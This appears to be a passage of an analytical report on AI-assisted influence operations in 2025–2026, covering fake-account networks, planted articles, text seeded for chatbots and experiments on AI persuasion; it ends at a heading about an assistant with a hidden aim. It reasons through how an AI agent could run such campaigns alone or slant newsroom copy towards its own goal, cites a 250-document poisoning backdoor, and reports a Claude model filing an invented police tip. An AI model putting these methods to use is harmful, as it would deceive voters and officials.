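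If Sellek is right, the agents never had to pass a sign-up check, because somebody paid to avoid it. His figures imply that nine in ten accounts were useless from the start or soon became so, the same share as in the invented quarry campaign. Sellek has an interest in making the project sound small and harmless, but the official was anonymous and may have seen only that the accounts existed, not how the company got them. The posts both supported and opposed Benjamin Netanyahu, which would fit either a technical test or an attempt to stir up argument.

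In August, Meta described attackers' experiments with AI as a "technically significant development", though it had not yet seen them use agents extensively at scale. It said that AI was now part of systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. TikTok also reported in 2026 that people were using AI to create accounts and content on its platform. Hundreds of agents may be enough to alarm an intelligence agency but still be very few for a company that acts against hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter.

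### Who followed the Iranian accounts

Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian network's accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026, according to the New York Times investigation. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, shared popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Meta seems to have found at least part of this network. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026) describes an Iranian operation on Facebook and Instagram in which dozens of fake accounts posed as American citizens and used AI to make political content and memes.

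The officials did not say how many of the 80,000 followers were real people. The true number could be smaller for three reasons. Some followers may have been bots, which follow many accounts to look normal. If investigators added up the accounts' follower counts, they would have counted a person who followed ten of the accounts ten times. The accounts may also have followed one another. If 283 accounts all follow each other, their follower counts add up to 283 × 282 = 79,806 without any outside followers. There is no evidence that the Iranian operators did this, but the example shows why a follower total is weak evidence of reach until someone has checked who the followers are.

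Even if all 80,000 followers were different American adults, they would be about three in every 10,000 adults in the country. Only some of them would have seen any particular post, and a person who follows an account for its jokes may ignore its politics.

If only a quarter of the followers were real, some 20,000 people would still have chosen to follow accounts run by AI agents, in campaigns that the same officials called crude. That would be a far better result than OpenAI's Chinese clusters achieved with human staff. Checking this would require the platforms to publish how many established accounts followed, viewed and replied, and whether any of the tagged journalists or politicians responded.

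### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe what a more capable version of these campaigns might look like. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

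The campaigns of 2026 had some of these features. Their agents coordinated with one another, used several platforms and needed little supervision. It is doubtful that they adapted well, because operators who describe their own agents' comments as unsuccessful, as Sellek does, had presumably not found a way to learn quickly from failure.

A swarm could in principle find a larger audience by publishing many versions of a message and producing more of the ones people answer, but its accounts would need some real viewers to begin with. Suppose 2% of viewers reply to one version of a post and 3% to another. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 3,800 views of each version to detect the difference reliably. An account with 50 viewers per post would have to publish 76 posts of each version. A thousand such accounts could learn much faster by pooling their results,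 because one round of posts would get 50,000 views, enough to compare 13 versions at once.

Schroeder and colleagues also worry that swarms will fabricate consensus by making it look as though many independent people agree. This may not require any followers, because fake accounts can post on pages that already have an audience. If 20 residents are discussing the quarry on a local page and ten fake neighbours join in on the same side, the balance of opinion on that page changes at once. A councillor who reads the page to find out what voters think could easily be misled.

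Simulations can help researchers study how agents divide up work or whether they begin to coordinate without instructions, but they are much less useful for predicting reach. When AI models also play the audience, every simulated reader is present and paying attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether an operation can attract an audience, which most real operations have failed to do.

### The 2026 midterms

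The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were an obvious opportunity to use the new methods. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the vote, American officials and researchers feared that foreign governments would run AI-planned campaigns against voters, but it was not clear that they were doing so. Two people familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia had been the most aggressive. The Doppelgänger campaign ran in this period, and X removed most of its quote-posts within days. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports a further round of suspensions, in which X linked the accounts to Iran, China and Russia.

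*After the Vote* (2026), by the monitoring firm Open Measures, describes large numbers of posts alleging election fraud. Thousands of accounts pointed to power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations and suggested that someone had caused them on purpose. The rumours came from prominent accounts and communities that had spread similar stories about earlier elections, and declined sharply after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. When he later cast doubt on the voting machines, his posts excited some activists but did not spread widely or lead to street protests.

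Open Measures' findings give an idea of the competition a new fake account would have faced. It would have been competing for attention with well-known people who had built up followers over years, and even their stories collapsed within days. Open Measures did not set out to measure foreign networks of AI accounts, so its findings cannot show that none were active.

*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, September 2026) describes a classified review of the 2024 election that US agencies completed in 2025. Matishak's sources said that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and that the agencies had found no evidence that any of them succeeded in interfering. Outsiders cannot check what the agencies counted as success. An operation that shifted a few thousand opinions might not have counted, or might have left no trace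 the agencies could find.

### Distribution as the bottleneck

One explanation for the low engagement is that operators had trouble getting people to see their posts, not writing them, and AI has not solved that problem. A person who looks at 200 posts a day will still look at about 200 when twice as many exist. Platforms choose those 200 largely by predicting what each user will respond to, and they have little reason to expect a response to a new account. AI also makes writing easier for everyone else, so a fake account has more competitors than before.

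In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, a longtime researcher of online propaganda, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

The operators in Anthropic's nine cases all used Claude but distributed the results in different ways, which allows a rough comparison. The networks that relied on new accounts and websites attracted almost nobody. The widest authentic reach came where state media broadcast the material on radio or television. Broadcasters also have trained editors and years of practice, so distribution may not explain the whole difference. Even an established outlet does not guarantee every item a large audience. One post that Anthropic traced to a Sputnik channel on Telegram had about 2,000 views. Still, the comparison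 suggests that writing quality was not the main obstacle for the networks of fake accounts, since they used Claude too.

Researchers at Clemson University found a similar advantage for operations with existing audiences. They studied 11 false stories about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, had spread through social media influencers. In the week after each story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X, according to the Clemson professor Darren Linvill in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The researchers counted messages, so the figure does not show how many people read or believed the stories. Even so, it far exceeds anything known about the French agency's 8,913 articles. The operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026)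 also tried to borrow credibility or readers from elsewhere, through front organisations and planted articles.

A network of fake accounts can sometimes build a huge audience of its own. Facebook told the US Congress in 2017 that as many as 126 million people might have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff had posed as Americans for more than two years. The company had hundreds of employees, bought advertisements and faced much weaker moderation than operators do now. Its example suggests that patience and lax moderation mattered more than producing text cheaply. An AI agent could easily be patient, but its accounts would have to stay up long enough to build an audience.

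### The operations nobody caught

Most people who saw the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook did so before the company understood what the agency was doing. This supports another explanation for the low engagement, that investigators mostly catch the clumsy operations and the successful ones remain hidden.

Some operations come to light only by accident. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers learned from leaked internal documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Iranian agents had worked for months before the public heard of them. Danny Citrinowicz, an Iran specialist at Tel Aviv University's Institute for National Security Studies, said in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post that nobody can yet identify AI-driven campaigns systematically.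 The US government's cuts to its own units add to the problem. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between federal agencies and their state and industry partners before the midterms.

If investigators catch failed operations more often than successful ones, they will underestimate how often operations succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of 100 operations win a large audience and 90 fail, and that investigators catch 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures. They would find two successes and 54 failures and conclude that one operation in 28 succeeds, when the true figure is one in ten. A much larger error would require a much larger difference in detection rates. If half of all operations succeeded and investigators still saw one success in 28, failures would have to be 27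 times as likely to get caught.

That seems implausible for operations that seek a mass following. A large audience makes an account easier to notice, because journalists, rivals and ordinary users see it and some become suspicious. Success may therefore raise the chance of detection, in which case the published cases would make operations look more effective than they are. An account can be popular without anyone realising who runs it, as the Internet Research Agency's pages were, but platforms and outside researchers have since spent years looking for networks of that kind. The scarcity of AI-run operations with large audiences is therefore fairly good evidence that such audiences are hard to build, although it is stronger evidence about the models and methods of 2025 than about those of late 2026.

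The argument is much weaker for operations that can work without a visible audience, such as the ten fake neighbours on the quarry page or private messages to officials. Some websites may be aimed at chatbots rather than people. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states which, according to researchers, was designed to make AI chatbots favour certain candidates. Judged by visits and shares, such a site would look like a failure even if a chatbot was repeating its claims to voters. The French agency also wrote its articles to rise in search rankings, so its lack of followers may understate what it could have achieved.

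Chatbots sometimes repeat false stories. Two weeks before the midterms, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Voters who asked those tools about Talarico could have come across the accusation without seeing the account that posted it.

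## Reaching people through outlets and people they already trust

Newspapers, radio stations and well-known politicians already have an audience, so an operation that gets one of them to carry its message avoids much of the work of building a following for a fake account. It also gains some of the carrier's credibility. Ben Nimmo, in remarks carried by Michigan Public (2024), stressed that content has to reach people in a way that seems credible. An established outlet can provide that if the person who decides what it carries accepts the content.

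### From an invented author to a published story

Suppose the agent in the quarry campaign invents a retired hydrologist who worries about the county's wells. A false identity usually enters public debate in six stages.

1. The author acquires a name, a biography and perhaps some earlier articles.
2. The author offers the local paper a finished article.
3. An editor decides whether it is interesting and plausible, and may check who wrote it.
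4. The paper publishes it.
5. Other outlets repeat the claim and cite the paper, so their readers never see where it came from.
6. A councillor responds, which makes the claim news again.

From the fifth stage on, everyone relies on a check that the first editor may have done in five minutes. One lenient editor can therefore be enough. If 50 editors decide independently and each has a 5% chance of accepting the article, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If better checking cut each editor's chance to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 22%. (These figures are invented, and a county with one newspaper offers only one attempt.)

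### Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's October 2026 report on "false fronts" describes a similar Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented at least seven journalists and offered articles under their names, mostly about the US-Iran conflict, to small and medium-sized websites on international affairs. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the earliest to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026.

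The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who studied Storm-1516, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He adds that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. Good writing did little for the networks of fake accounts because hardly anyone saw their posts, but it matters more when an editor reads every pitch and rejects the clumsy ones.

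Some of the outlets did less checking than others. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. It later took down the author pages. Another invented author posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in its community section, where anyone can sign up to write and staff do not review posts before publication.

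Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four on the Breakout Scale. The same people also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and were rated Category Two. The French agency's fake news sites were also in Category Two, though they had about 90 times as many articles.

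It is less clear that many people read the Iranian articles. They often drew few comments or reactions, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is the audience for everything it publishes. OpenAI's total also includes republished articles, so editors accepted an article fewer than 100 times. Nobody outside the operation knows how many pitches failed. A hundred successes from 200 pitches would suggest that editors hardly checked, while a hundred from 10,000 would suggest that they usually did.

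### Dark Clark

The Russian operation in the same report went further by hiring local researchers. OpenAI called the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented director of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Using Clark's name, the operators paid the researchers to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI found no sign that the researchers knew they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

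Most of the operation's known political effects came from separate fakes. In Ecuador, it spread an audio clip in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In March the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a state water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

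In Dark Clark's best-known story, the operators told their superior that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

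The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event. On 2 July the Polish publication Myśl Polska ran an article headlined "Zelensky as Bandera's successor". According to Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), the article accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist version of history. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

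Ordinary fact-checking would have done little to stop this story. A reporter who called the school could have confirmed that the event took place, because pupils and teachers had attended it. The false claim was about who had asked for the event, and checking that would have required a call to the education authority. For reporters in Poland, that authority was on another continent, and the Peruvian press had already covered the event by the time the story reached them.

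OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted, mainly because a political figure had responded in public. The rating reflects the furthest point the operation reached, and most of its other stories may have spread much less. The politician's suggestion did not become policy. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. It could independently confirm the press articles and the politician's reaction, but the evidence linking the email to the school event is largely the operators' own account, which OpenAI accepts.

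AI did surprisingly little of this. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superior, and to a lesser extent to translate, edit, fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Dark Clark is therefore good evidence that borrowed authority can help a false story spread widely, but weak evidence about what AI adds. The reports helped OpenAI catch the operators, so AI may have hurt them more than it helped.

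### Do real outlets bring more readers?

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and concludes that operations that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. On the Breakout Scale this is partly true by definition, because an operation enters Category Four when mainstream media amplify it. A fake account whose post got a million real views could score lower than an article that 300 people read in a small magazine. The size of the outlets' existing audiences is better evidence.

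Investigators also have to check that the outlet really carried the material. In October 2024 OpenAI rated the Russian operation "Stop News" as Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

### Broadcasters with an existing audience

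The operator in the Central African Republic already had Wagner's Radio Lengo Songo but still needed airtime on the national broadcaster. Anthropic reports that the operation got it in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state programme that trains foreign journalists. The exchange required no money, but an AI agent on its own has no training programme to offer.

Claude turned the operator's talking points into radio scripts and social media posts, and he told it to remove formatting that might reveal AI writing. It also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator described the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them. Much of Claude's work was office management for a radio station that already had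 listeners.

Anthropic linked him to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group and later came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude connected to a senior Politology figure in the country. Dark Clark's operators also often asked ChatGPT about Politology, but OpenAI could not establish that they belonged to the organisation.

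Anthropic also banned four accounts used for editorial work for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service. A third prepared captions, news tickers and voice-over scripts for live television, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one item went on air.

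These desks already had the audiences of established channels, and AI mainly let one employee do the work of several. To make a claim look independently confirmed, several outlets repeated it. In one case Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings. Anthropic does not know what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, so nobody can say how much Claude enlarged their audience.

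### The Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute had no comparable audience, but it listed prominent figures such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. On its website, registered in February 2025, it claimed to represent an "expert community" in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found at least three of its own current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute.

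OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the site were copies of work published elsewhere. One study of migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

The operators, very probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute, reply to Substack users and design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. They did not use it to write the site's articles. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

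Typical posts drew few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Listing Chomsky as an expert did not bring his readers to the site, because he never mentioned it to them.

| Operation | Who carried the message | What AI mainly did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Schools, Peruvian and Polish media, a politician | Internal reports, some fake documents and scripts | Five |
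| Bogus Bylines | About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets | Polished articles, pitches, comments | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Central African radio | A Wagner-founded station and the national broadcaster | Scripts, posts, staff management | Four |
| Burke Institute | Its own website, accounts and Telegram channels | Promotional posts and logos | Three |

### Text planted for chatbots

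Many people now trust a chatbot to summarise the news, and no editor approves each answer. Planted text can get into those answers through web search or training data. A chatbot that searches the web may include a false page in its summary, sometimes within days of the page being published. If a developer has collected the page as training material, the model may repeat its false claims without a source. Training takes much longer, though, and mixes the page with everything else the developer collected on the subject.

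In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents could teach models of very different sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is probably much harder to plant a political belief that thousands of other documents contradict.

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large set of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so the group suspected the sites were meant for software that gathers text for AI models.

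Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that about 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. Some of its questions were neutral, but others assumed the story was true or asked for help spreading it. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

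Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. About 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that the references mostly reflected gaps in reliable coverage. When reliable sources have written little about a rumour, a chatbot may find only the sites that spread it.

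The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found in October 2025 that about 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was just over a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for those that invited propaganda. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing its claims, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

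These differences would make sense if the result depends heavily on what else chatbots can find on the subject. A false claim about the quarry might compete with three reliable articles, compared with thousands for one about President Zelenskyy. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools soon repeated it. An agent might therefore mislead chatbots more easily about a county council than about a war, although far fewer people would ask about the council. None of these tests measured whether users believed the answers.

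### Editors and officials as a gate

Editors can be stricter than platforms because an editor with 60 pitches and room for four has to reject most of them anyway. A publisher may also be sued for libel. But small outlets have few staff, and free, well-written articles appeal to them.

Paying writers can help an outlet check who they are. In 2025 Wired published an article by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who turned out not to exist. The editors became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details that the magazine's payment system required, and they retracted the article. An author who asks for no fee avoids that check, so an AI agent without a bank account can more easily publish in outlets that rely on unpaid contributions. Those outlets need another way to establish who is writing.

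Officials face a different problem, because they often have to accept messages from strangers and follow instructions from superiors. A head teacher may have little reason to doubt an email from the education authority. Calling a number the school already had would have exposed the Lima email, but schools don't have time to check every instruction this way, so such calls make most sense for unusual requests.

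Some forums also require a person to appear, so an operator needs people willing to speak. Anthropic found that an operator it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, while making sure that neither mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic says in its summary that testimony was delivered, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm this.

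### What an agent could do alone

Bogus Bylines would be the easiest of the operations described here for an agent to copy without human partners. Nearly everything OpenAI saw its operators do was writing, and an agent could keep the personas of seven invented journalists consistent for longer than a tired employee could. The agent would have trouble with an editor who wanted to meet the author. It would also lose much of its work if one editor exposed a name, since others could then look for the same byline.

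An agent can also write to officials directly. Bot Mutiny reports that a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police during a test, and that it took two months to detect and report the mistake. Anyone can use a public tip form, so submitting the tip took no great skill, and the agent would have gained leverage only if a detective had acted on it.

Impersonating a trusted person may not require an editor or official. In the operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. People chose the activist and set up the account, but an AI agent could carry out the conversations.

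An AI agent would find it much harder to run a research centre like Dark Clark's alone, because the centre's researchers expected wages. A radio station would be harder still, unless the agent already works there. The Russian desks gave Claude routine editing work in newsrooms that had their own audiences. An AI assistant in the same position with a goal of its own could slant copy without inventing an author or sending a pitch, and would only have to get past the colleague who reads its drafts.

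## How far AI messages and conversations change beliefs

An agent that has reached a reader, through its own account or someone else's newspaper, still has to convince them. Researchers can study this step separately because they can pay people for their attention. In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement. Some, chosen at random, then talk to an AI model instructed to change their minds, while the others talk to one about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the difference between the two groups is the persuasion effect.

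### The largest experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved it by 11.8 points. These are shifts in average agreement, and many participants may only have become less sure of a view they still held, so a ten-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

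A 200-word message from the same kind of model moved readers by about 7 points, compared with 10 or more for a conversation. The message figure is more relevant to an agent that mostly publishes posts, although few people read a post as carefully as a paid participant does. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

### What made the models persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

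The researchers also tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A laptop can run a model of that size, so an agent without access to the big companies' models might still be persuasive.

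The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic request: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

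Tailoring arguments to each individual added only 0.4 points on average to the models' persuasive effect, though many people had expected AI to persuade this way. The team tried putting participants' opinions into the model's instructions, training models on personal data and using such data to select replies, and no method added more than one point. This is probably because even the models without personal data could respond to what the participant had just said, and a person's actual objection is more useful to a persuader than their age or party. The best facts about a policy may also be much the same for everyone. But the researchers used only an opening opinion, a short explanation of it and nine personal details. They did not test an agent that had read years of somebody's messages, which would know far more.

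The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims passed an automated fact-check, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate.

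The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. It probably ran out of well-supported claims and moved on to weaker ones. An agent would therefore gain little by lying deliberately, but one that cared only about persuading people would tell them many false things anyway.

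### Voters in three countries

Most people have no firm opinion on many of those 707 issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, the choice between two candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia, the participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant than the targets of a disguised agent would be.

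On a 100-point scale, the model that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The American effects were probably smaller because people had been hearing about Trump for nine years and had little left to learn. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

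Here too, arguments about policy and evidence worked better than talk about a candidate's personality, and the models became less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts. The models were told to be truthful but still made false claims, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

### Newer models and human experts

Recent AI models may be more persuasive than humans, whereas earlier ones seemed only to match them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies that compared the two directly and found almost no difference. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that most earlier research used older models. They tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for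 letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison favours the chatbot because participants spent much longer with it than with the video, which lasted a minute at most.

Chen and colleagues could not confirm that facts are the key to persuasion. They gave their models the instruction Hackenburg's team had used, which told models to use information, and it did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok, but in a second experiment an adapted version cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

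In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, professional fundraisers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

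| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI after practising against it and seeing what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, as the debaters had done. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12.

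An AI agent trying to pass as a person would reveal itself if it wrote three hundred words in under a second. If it kept its replies short and slow, it would be about as persuasive as a very good debater. An agent that openly said it was an AI could write long, fast replies and keep its full advantage. In several experiments, labeling messages as coming from an AI did not make them less persuasive.

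The limits changed both the speed and the length of the messages, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't prove that the number of claims causes persuasion, which Chen and colleagues' results put in doubt. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

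The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An agent that needed lasting support would have to return to the same people, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations like these add up.

A change of opinion also doesn't predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by up to 20 percentage points, but the AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

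### Exposure and acceptance

In all these experiments, researchers recruited and paid their audiences. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts it.

In two experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 worked about as well as videos of human advocates. In the experiment that included a follow-up, more than half the effect remained five weeks later. A conversation produced a lasting gain of about 5 percentage points in support.

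The researchers then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. Offering $1 for taking part lowered the cost per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, was cheapest. Dividing the cost of a conversation by its lasting effect gave $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with their estimate of $100 for conventional video advertising.

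The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect would survive on YouTube, where people pay less attention than in an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They also assumed that a conversation would work just as well outside the survey, even though people who came from the advertisements engaged less than survey participants did. The figures are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising, but better evidence of how few people accept an invitation to talk.

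A large effect on people who talk to a chatbot becomes much smaller when averaged over everyone invited, because few take part. The paid invitation reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages.

- If all 8,253 had talked to it, a lasting effect of 5 points would have produced about 413 new supporters.
- Only one in 113 did, so the expected number is 73 × 0.05, or about four.
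- Spread across everyone who saw the invitation, the effect is 0.04 points instead of 5.

Those four supporters would have cost about $264 in advertising and gift cards, which an agent without money could not pay. The invented quarry campaign was assumed to change the minds of one in twenty of its 2,000 readers. With an effect of 5 points, all 2,000 would have to stop and talk. If they responded like the people who saw this advertisement, about 18 would talk and one would change their mind.

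### An assistant with a hidden aim

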